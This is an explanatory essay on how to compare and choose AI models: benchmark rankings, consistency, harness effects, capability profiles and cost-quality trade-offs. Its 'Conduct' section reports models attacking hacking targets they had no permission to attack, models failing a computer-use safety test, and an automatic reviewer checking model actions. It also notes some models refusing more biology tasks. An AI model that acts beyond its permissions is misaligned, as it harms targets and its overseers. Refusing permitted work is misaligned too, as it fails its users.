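The ranking of two models from the same developer can also change with the task. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored much higher than its Claude Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, while Opus stayed ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Mowshowitz uses Opus for editing because it does that better, and Fable for difficult, complex or long jobs.

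GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the ECI, and Fable led clearly on Epoch AI's own work. But in November's results from GDPx, the SemiAnalysis benchmark of fields where advanced AI is most valuable, Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 16.4% on 206 tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Although Astra came first overall, Kan and colleagues call it "bad" at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came sixth, with 10.1%, but was the best model in biology. The researchers think this is probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more biology tasks.

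Kan and colleagues believe their ranking reflects the models' true ability in these fields, and that the enthusiasm for Neon on social media reflects how pleasant it is to work with. They describe OpenAI's new models as extremely unpleasant. Even if they are right about ability, someone who works with a model for eight hours a day may sensibly choose a somewhat less capable one that is more pleasant to use.

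Taste is even harder to capture in a score. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable to recreate a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks of the finished site, including some by other AI models, found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the next was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. This is one user's experience, but a test of factual accuracy would not have detected these problems.

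### Consistency

A model's average score doesn't show whether it would succeed again on the same task. Small error rates also add up over a long job. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time gets five steps right in a row 86% of the time and 20 steps 54% of the time.

A model's errors on repeated attempts at the same task often aren't independent. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Sol therefore failed many of the same tasks every time, and further attempts would have solved few of them.

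Whether failures are persistent or random matters a lot to a user. Suppose one model always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%, while a second has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both average 80%. The first model's user can learn which tasks to leave to people, while the second's has to check everything. But when checking takes little effort, as it does for code with good automatic tests, the second model is better because it can try again until it succeeds.

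Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published enough detail to roughly distinguish the two kinds of failure. They ran each model three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs, or 92%. Three of the five failures came from one task that it never solved, and the other two must have come from one or two tasks that it solved on other runs. It therefore solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks on all three runs, or 86% to 90%.

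### Conduct

A capable agent can also do things its user never wanted. In OpenAI's test of safe computer use, Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate was 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 2.4%, although Fable scored 4.5 points higher on the Intelligence Index.

Models with nearly the same capability score can behave very differently. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack targets it had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, though the two were only 0.3 points apart on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI designed the test to check for a problem it already knew about, so Astra's result may not extend to other kinds of misconduct.

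An index maker could include a conduct score, as Artificial Analysis does for giving a wrong answer instead of declining. But in an average, a high coding score would offset a low conduct score. A bank would more likely set a maximum rate of misconduct and reject every model that exceeds it, however capable.

The software around a model can change its behavior too. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, adding an automatic reviewer to check the model's actions cut Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. The difference between the two models was nearly 20 points without the reviewer and 2.5 points with it. Whether this difference should affect a buyer's choice depends on whether they will use the reviewer.

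### The harness

Changes to the harness can also affect capability scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI ran Astra through its own harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", though it says the changes weren't aimed at this benchmark. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but the note about changed settings applies only to Astra, so the gap may reflect the settings as well as the models.

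OpenAI also gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for clean code that maintainers could merge. The instruction resembles one that Astra gets in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Astra finished within 0.2 points of first place on the main version of FrontierCode with this instruction. The score is a fair guide for Codex users, but a company that runs Astra through its own software may get messier code.

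Two testers can also get noticeably different results for the same models on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's results and by 7.1 points in those of Artificial Analysis. The benchmark makes up 10% of the current Intelligence Index, so this 5-point difference changes the gap between the models' index scores by half a point, enough to break a tie. Some of the difference may be chance, since the benchmark has only 66 tasks.

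A standard harness helps index makers because it makes differences in scores easier to attribute to the models. A developer's own harness can be closer to what its customers will use, and a buyer who can get a model only through one product should care about how the model performs in that product. An index that mixes scores from both kinds of harness doesn't measure either the models or the combinations very clearly, and its readers usually won't know which harness produced which score.

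### Judging leaderboards by what they predict

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that a leaderboard of agents should predict how well they will do on new work, so its makers should check whether its ranking holds for such work. They focus on agents that help run and maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps.

Similar average scores can hide useful differences. In one study, turning on a model's extended reasoning raised its clarity score from 61% to 92% and reduced hallucinations from 12% to 5%, but it didn't improve data retrieval and made the process 21.5% slower. An engineer who reads the reports would probably want reasoning on, while an automated system that only uses the data would do better without the delay.

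Language models were less reliable judges than human experts on a sample of 30 maintenance scenarios. The reliability of their ratings was 0.61, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for the experts. Changing the judge can change the ranking even if the agents stay the same.

The researchers' most direct evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, which had a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. On the planning track, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. On the execution track, it was −0.13 for 13 teams, so the public ranking did not predict the final one. With so few teams, however, the confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

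Narrow gaps between scores could explain some of the instability. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied. Teams with close scores are hard to rank for the same reason leading models are, so a public leaderboard could fail to order them and still separate good entries from bad ones.

Patel and colleagues propose three checks, each harder than the last:

- Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and see whether the order holds on the rest.
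- Rank them on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks without changing their meaning, for instance by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

They would then give each agent a score:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (instability of its rank across the checks) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks)

The weights α, β and γ haven't been set, and would be chosen to predict the rankings in the harder checks as well as possible. PV stands for predictive validity, which is a correlation across many agents and so describes a whole ranking, but the formula gives each agent an average with penalties for unevenness. Depending on the weights, a steady, mediocre agent could score higher than one that is excellent at pumps and poor at chillers, which would be the wrong result for a company that only has pumps.

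*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper with no new controlled experiments. It sets out in advance the conditions a controlled study should meet if the position is right, such as a correlation below 0.85 between rankings on familiar and new tasks on at least two of the three checks. The researchers promise to publish the position as refuted if a study doesn't meet these conditions, and they describe the existing evidence as "too thin to confirm" it.

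The general principle is sound, and it also applies to indices of language models. A capability index deserves a buyer's trust to the extent that it predicts results on work like the buyer's. However, all three checks use variations on an existing benchmark. An agent's rank could stay the same under every rewording and still poorly predict how well it handles a particular factory's incomplete records, so the factory would need to collect some results of its own.

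### When the general score predicts better

The obvious alternative to a general index is a benchmark from the right field, but this can be a worse predictor. The six models in OpenAI's table provide a small test. Using the index or one coding benchmark to predict which of two models does better on another coding benchmark gives the following results:

| Used to predict | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode Main | DeepSWE |
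|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 12 of 15 pairs | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| FrontierCode Main | 10 of 15 | – | 6 of 15 |
| DeepSWE | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | – |

The index predicted Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode better than either coding benchmark did, but it predicted DeepSWE worse. It had some advantage on Terminal-Bench because it included an easier version of that test. Still, a total score can predict better than a single coding benchmark for the same reason that it can predict better than an exam subscore, and the general index is a reasonable choice for someone who knows only that a job involves programming.

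General scores also predict results on paid work when models differ enough in strength, as they did in Zhu's predictive test. In Epoch AI's October test, the leading proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between tests, but they took the top two places on GDPx, where the best model from any other developer scored 10.9%. A buyer who shortlisted the top two models on the ECI would have included the winner of both GDPx and Epoch AI's test.

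How much a difference in general ability matters also depends on how hard the work is. On Kryukov and Petrov's Rails tasks, the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in 90% of runs, while Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 92%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3 solved 7.1% of tasks and Opus 5 solved 30.0%. A developer doing routine Rails work would lose very little by choosing Kimi K3, but a laboratory that needed help with research workflows would do much better with Opus 5.

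## Reporting a profile instead of one score

A profile reports a model's results on different tests or abilities separately, which reveals differences that a single score hides. A reader can see, for example, that a model is strong in coding and weak in law. But each score in a profile is based on fewer tests than the overall score, and someone has to decide which abilities get their own score.

### Indices for one field

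Epoch AI publishes versions of its capability index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For each field, it keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index and finds the capability that best fits a model's scores on that field's benchmarks alone. The invented models P and Q from the earlier example both had a general capability of 160, a score that averaged out their differences in coding and law. If each field had enough benchmarks like the ones in that example, P would get about 167 in coding and 153 in law, and Q about 154 and 166.

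Field-specific scores rest on little data, though. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a field, compared with four for the general index. To calculate a 90% interval, Epoch AI takes about 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes. For each set, it redraws the model's results at random ten times, with repeats allowed, and re-estimates its capability each time. If a model has only two results, half of these redraws contain one result twice and omit the other. The width of the interval then depends heavily on how far apart the two results are. A model that did about equally well on both can have a narrow interval even if it would have done much better or worse on a third benchmark.

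The field versions also can't show whether AI is advancing faster in mathematics than in programming, because the scaling makes every field rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still show a one-off jump, or one developer's models pulling ahead in a field. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the cybersecurity version Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the whole scale with its older method.

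Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* covers more kinds of work, with six indices for professional fields. Their weights are:

| Index | AA-Briefcase | AA-Omniscience, knowledge | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | HLE-Diamond | AutomationBench-AA | GDP.pdf | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | 30% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% | – |
| Strategy & Ops | 30% | 25% | 5% | – | 35% | 5% | – |
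| Legal | 25% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Healthcare & Medical | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 15% | – | 15% long medical records |
| Engineering | 15% | 30% | – | 20% | – | – | 20% science, 15% coding |
| Economics | 30% | 30% | – | 25% | – | 15% | – |

All six indices include AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up between 45% of the weight (engineering) and 70% (finance and law). The finance and legal indices have the same six components, and no weight differs by more than five percentage points. Their knowledge questions come from the relevant field, so the two indices can differ there, but a model that is better at AA-Briefcase will move up in both. If the same model leads both indices, that is much weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

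The Legal Index has no dedicated test of legal work, although some of AA-Briefcase's office projects may involve it. Artificial Analysis has a separate evaluation of legal work but leaves it out of this index. The index's largest component tests recall of statutes, doctrines and procedure. The Healthcare & Medical Index measures work in its field more directly, since 15% of it comes from a test of reasoning over long, fragmented patient records.

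Artificial Analysis sets the weights by how often each kind of activity occurs in a field, using a classification similar to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Frequency is a reasonable starting point, but it can differ greatly from importance. A lawyer may write routine emails every day and check a filing deadline only once a month, but a missed deadline is more likely to lose the case. Each index is also an average, so a gain on one component can offset a loss on another. In the Legal Index, a model that loses 20 points on non-hallucination can make up the loss by answering 10 percentage points more legal questions correctly, though few law firms would consider the two equivalent.

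### Axes that come from the scores

Instead of choosing fields in advance, researchers can let a statistical model find the abilities. Multidimensional item response models extend the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index. With two abilities, θ_1 and θ_2, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_1 and a_2 are its loadings, which set how much it depends on each ability. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a high level of one can make up for a low level of the other. A non-compensatory version gives each ability its own curve and multiplies their values. If a model's curves give 90% for coding and 20% for law, its expected score on a task that needs both is 18%.

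The scores alone don't determine what the axes are. In the earlier example with two coding tests and two law tests, the first component looked like general ability and the second separated coding from law. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees produces another description of the same data:

| | General ability | Coding versus law | Coding ability | Law ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of the coding tests | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
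| Loadings of the law tests | 0.87 | −0.39 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Both pairs of axes account for 90% of each test's variance and imply the same correlations between the tests. A chart based on the first pair would show one general ability and a leaning towards coding or law, while a chart based on the second would show two skills and no general ability. Requiring every loading to be positive rules out the first pair but still allows many others, including one in which the coding tests measure only a shared ability and the law tests measure that ability plus a skill specific to law.

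A Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from August 2026 has four axes, which its makers named after the benchmarks closest to each: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each model or group of people on the scale, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the makers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on the previous ones.

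The four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, so the extra axes contain real information. But no leading model had taken the benchmarks that mainly define the fourth axis, so the leading models' positions on it came from the analysis's assumptions. A chart that gives all four axes equal visual weight would therefore be misleading.

Kearns also produced a profile, using the structured capabilities model, which separates ability from model size and gives each set of puzzles its own error term. Kearns identifies three main abilities by looking at which puzzles load on them. As AI models grow, the first ability to improve is simple counting and parsing, followed by judgments about meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and then tracking many steps. These interpretations seem plausible, but someone else could give the abilities different names based on the same loadings.

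To test how well the abilities predict scores, Kearns hid one of 19 sets of puzzles at a time and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden set to fit a prediction of the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for abilities from principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles. Kearns's profile may be easier to interpret than one from principal components, but there is little evidence that it predicts better.

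### Profiles based on what tasks demand

All of these statistical profiles depend on which other models are in the data, so a model's profile can change when new models are added. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, avoids this by defining its axes before looking at the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand a task can make. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

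Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above, with three example tasks for each level. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten easy sums marked as a single task rate higher for length than one sum, but no higher for quantitative reasoning, even though a model is more likely to get at least one wrong. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

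GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions that rated no higher on any other scale and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the model would succeed half the time.

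For Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural science, this left about 3,800 questions. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. If someone repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would not change. This is an advantage over a radar chart of percentages, where 70% for logic and 50% for law may only mean that the logic questions were easier.

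ADeLe has no overall total, and in its simplest use a strength doesn't make up for a weakness. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the comparison predicts failure because the second ability is too low, despite the surplus on the third scale.

The ratings also show what existing benchmarks demand. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding. If an index averages both into a reasoning score, the result depends mainly on the mix of tests.

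### How well demand levels predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text instead. One used the average of the text's word vectors, numbers that capture how words are used. The other was a small Llama model they had fine-tuned for the task.

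The table shows each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it rates a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The numbers in brackets are calibration errors, which measure the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
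|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels only matched the fine-tuned model's AUROC, but training with them took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. Their advantage was larger on new benchmarks, which are the closest of the three kinds of test to a user's own work.

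However, this advantage came mostly from models that didn't reason at length before answering. For GPT-4o, the demand levels had an AUROC of 0.83 on new benchmarks, against 0.74 for the fine-tuned predictor. For o1, an early reasoning model, they were 0.71 and 0.70. The researchers attribute the weaker results for reasoning models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. But o1 is much more like today's leading models than GPT-4o is.

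Microsoft says the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, so accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks is probably lower. The questions were all text, and few tested anything like an agent's work, although Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes predictions for "any tasks".

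These results also show which questions a given model will fail, rather than which of two models will do better. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the predictions to send each task to the most suitable model. This is sensible, but the AUROC figures don't show whether it would beat sending every task to the strongest model.

The profile also has weaknesses as a description. Few questions were at level 5 or above, so the researchers added an artificial point to each curve at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half of the total weight. For models with abilities above 5, the exact number depends heavily on this assumption. The 18 scales also overlap. The scale for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two others, and the six most informative scales predicted success about as well as the full set.

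A revised version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Nature* in April. It adds checks with other models as raters and compares the scales with rival classifications, including Bloom's taxonomy from education. Other researchers have so far mostly built on the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to the estimated share of the world's population that could solve each question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to help measure propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Both use the rubrics unchanged, so neither independently tests whether these are the right 18 scales.

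### Axes from psychology and policy

Theories of the human mind are another source of axes. Haznitrama and colleagues use their neuropsychological tests to measure abstract reasoning, working memory and cognitive flexibility. In the flexibility test, a model sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colours, and the rule changes without warning after five correct answers in a row. More models reached the human range on this test than on the other two.

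Even a well-established test can rank models differently when the answer format changes. On text versions of the pattern puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 56% to 54% when the models chose from eight options. When they had to write out the answer, GPT-5 won by 60.5% to 38.5%. If a profile gave one number for abstract reasoning, which of the two models ranked higher would depend on the format its makers had picked.

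Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and speed. A model earns up to 10% for each, with full marks for matching a well-educated adult. The ten results add up to one AGI score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A zero there lowers the total by only 10 points, so a model could reach 90% without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and publish the ten scores next to the total.

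Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also has ten abilities, including perception, learning and social cognition. It proposes comparing a model's result on each ability with the range of results from a representative sample of adults, and it doesn't add the results up. The comparison gives each ability's score a meaningful unit, but it requires large numbers of people to do the same tasks under the same conditions as the models.

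The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025), designed for policymakers, rate the state of AI as a whole on nine five-level scales, including language, creativity and the handling of objects. Level 5 means fully matching human abilities, and the first edition put AI mostly at levels 2 and 3. A step from level 2 to level 3 in language needn't be as large as the same step in vision, so an average of the levels would mean very little, and the OECD doesn't publish one. The indicators can help a government think about education or jobs, but they can't help anyone choose between two models because they don't rate individual models.

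### What happened to HELM

HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, was an early and thorough attempt to get people to look at more than accuracy. It tested 30 models on 16 core sets of tasks, using seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM could measure 98 of the 112 possible results per model. Previously, the average model had results on less than a fifth of the core tasks.

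Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so the separate robustness and fairness scores added less information than they would have if the three were independent. Later versions of HELM were smaller. HELM Capabilities covers only five benchmarks, and safety has its own leaderboard. Separating capabilities from safety prevents a high score on one from offsetting a low score on the other, but the main ranking no longer includes a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which was one of the better reasons for having seven measures.

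### What a good profile includes

A profile needs an interval for every score, because some scores can be much more precise than others. Suppose a model scores 55% on both the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond. If the items are random samples of the work they represent, the 95% intervals are about ±12 points for the first and ±3 for the second. A radar chart usually hides this difference because it plots both scores without intervals.

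The differences between axes are less precise still, and they are what gives a profile its shape. If two axes have the same spread, each has a reliability of R, and they correlate at r, then

reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and their correlation is 0.73, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.63, so more than a third of its variation is noise. If the correlation is 0.85, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.33. Two reliable tests can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model is better at one skill than the other. Index makers should publish the reliability of the difference for any two axes they invite readers to compare, and merge axes that fail the test exam boards apply to subscores.

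A report can still include the total score, alongside its components, their weights and the range of ranks each model would have under other reasonable weights.

The main drawback of publishing more numbers is that developers have more to choose from in their advertising. If five models are equally good and luck decides which comes first on each axis, a given model has a 20% chance of leading on a single score, a 74% chance of leading on at least one of six independent axes, and a 98% chance with 18 axes. Real axes are correlated, which lowers these figures, but six models could each truthfully advertise a first place in the October 2026 results of the Intelligence Index.

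Index makers can limit selective reporting by fixing the axes and their order before they see any results, and by showing every model on every axis, with missing results marked as missing. They still can't stop a developer from quoting only the axis where its model scores best. A single total is harder to quote selectively, which is a fair argument for keeping one at the top of the page.

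## Choosing a model for a particular task

Index makers need a number that makes sense to everyone, but a buyer only has to choose a model for one set of tasks. The best choice depends on what the work is worth, how much harm a failure would do and how long people can wait for an answer.

### What a model is worth to one user

Economists call the benefit someone gets from a product its utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, applied this idea to leaderboards of language models. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy and any saving in cost, size or delay, but on a leaderboard a gain matters only if it changes the rank, and the cost of running the model usually doesn't matter. In their example, two simple methods score 78% and 81% on a task and the best model scores 92%. A lightweight model that scored 85% might suit many users, but the leaderboard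 gives developers little reason to build one.

Because users' preferences differ, they recommended that leaderboards publish costs and let each user set the weights and filter out unsuitable models. Users who don't know their weights can work them out by asking how much they would pay for a given improvement, such as cutting a model's delay from 200 milliseconds to 100.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard that works this way. It ranks models by their Dynascore:

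Dynascore = w_1M_1/r_1 + w_2M_2/r_2 + …

Here M is a measure such as accuracy or memory saved, and w is the weight the user gives it. The exchange rate r is how much of that measure is worth one point of performance. If one point is worth half a gigabyte of memory, each gigabyte saved counts as two points. The default rates come from the trade-offs among the models already on the leaderboard, and a given user may not accept those trade-offs.

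With the default weights, a small, fast model called FastText came last of seven at judging whether a text is positive or negative. When the researchers moved weight to speed and memory, it rose to third. With the default weights, even a dummy program that gives the same answer every time ranked above FastText, although its performance score was 36 and FastText's was 53. The program got full marks for fairness and robustness because changing the input never changes its answer.

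Some current sites also let users set priorities. The recommendation tool from Artificial Analysis covers intelligence, speed and cost. *Models Pie* (2026), a small site by the developer willks, re-sorts its table as users change the weights for good, fast and cheap, and users can focus "good" on coding or reasoning. These tools fit the ranking to a user's preferences, but the scores still come from public tests, not the user's own work.

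### Floors before averages

A minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded the dummy program before any averaging. Buyers can also set requirements they won't trade away, such as where a provider may store patient data, and rank only the models that meet them all.

*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) describes two simple ways to rank search systems. One sets a limit on cost or delay and ranks the remaining systems by accuracy, and the other sets a minimum accuracy and ranks by cost or delay. Neither requires deciding how many dollars a point of accuracy is worth. The drawback is that a ten-second limit excludes a model that takes 10.1 seconds, however good it is. It therefore makes sense to reserve strict limits for legal and safety requirements and to treat most other criteria as trade-offs.

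Users of AI Model Intelligence's *AI model picker* (2026) enter a budget and a minimum context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to the page, hard requirements "eliminate, not penalize", so a model that fails one is excluded rather than ranked lower. Artificial Analysis scores each Harvey LAB-AA task in a similar way, giving a piece of legal work zero if it contains a material hallucination.

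In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports a hallucination rate of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A buyer who will accept a rate of at most 50% on that test would reject both models, whatever their overall scores.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model has no failures in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. For an action like deleting a customer's records, denying the model permission is usually safer than relying on a test that found no failures.

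### Quality against cost and speed

One model dominates another if it is no worse and no more expensive, and is either better or cheaper. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. A buyer who cares only about quality and cost can ignore models that are not on the frontier, provided the quality score reflects the buyer's work.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis published these results for version 4.3 of its index:

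| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash have the same score, but Terra costs more than five times as much. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same score as GPT-6 Astra and costs more than twice as much, yet Artificial Analysis puts Fable on the frontier, presumably because its score before rounding is slightly higher. Someone who picked the highest point on the frontier would therefore pay $4.37 more per task for a fraction of an index point.

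The extra $4.37 could still be worth paying if Fable fails less often on the buyer's work. The expected cost of a task is

price + chance of failure × cost of a failure

The price of a model matters most when mistakes are cheap to fix. If a failure costs $50 in staff time to fix, Fable's success rate has to be about 9 percentage points higher to justify its price, but less than one point is enough if a failure costs $500.

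A firm's own costs can differ a lot from the published ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines cost per task as the average cost of completing an index task, using the same weights as the index. This is better than comparing prices per token, since some models use many more tokens than others for the same job. But the average includes long agent projects and research physics problems, so a firm that mostly summarises emails will pay much less per task, and the ratio between two models' costs may also change.

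Speed can decide the choice between models with similar accuracy and cost. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models on the customer service tasks of τ²-Bench and estimated response times of 262 seconds for Qwen3-Thinking and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6. That difference matters a great deal when a customer is waiting for a reply, but hardly at all for work that runs overnight.

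The same kind of trade-off arises in the software around a model. In one of the maintenance studies that Patel and colleagues collected, an agent that searched its documents once reached 50% to 68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. With repeated searches it reached about 90%, but took around two minutes. The study had only ten scenarios, though the difference is large.

The leading models also change quickly. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the Intelligence Index, but three points lower on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index. A programming team that upgraded because of the overall score could have got a worse model for its work.

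### A small private test

Models with nearly equal index scores often perform differently on a particular task, so it is worth testing the shortlisted models on real tasks typical of the firm's work. The firm should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Optima* describes a service that builds such a test from a firm's files or from records of its agents' past work, then compares models on quality, cost and time per task.

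Both models should attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help separate them. Let d be the share of tasks that exactly one model passes, and δ be model A's true pass rate minus model B's. Score each task +1 if only model A passes, −1 if only model B passes, and 0 otherwise. Over n tasks, the average score has an expected value of δ and a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n).

The number of tasks needed depends on how much risk of error the firm accepts. Researchers usually use a 5% significance level, which means that two equally good models would appear to differ only one time in 20. To meet this standard, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80% power, meaning that a true difference of δ will meet the standard four times out of five. For that, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total.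 Since 2.80² is 7.84, the required number of tasks is

n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Tasks that only one model passes (d) | True difference in pass rates (δ) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 620 |
| 20% | 10 points | 149 |
| 30% | 5 points | 933 |
| 30% | 10 points | 228 |
| 30% | 17 points | 74 |

Halving the difference between the models' pass rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. Testing both models on the same tasks considerably reduces that number. If the pass rates are 80% and 75%, as they could be in the first row, testing each model on a separate set would take about 1,090 tasks per model.

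A large difference between two models shows up after only a few dozen tasks. *Zoom Consistency* (2026) compared a specialist and a generalist model on 1,581 tasks of finding an item on a computer screen. The specialist alone was right on 24.2% of them, and the generalist alone on 5.0%. About 54 tasks would have been enough to show a difference that large.

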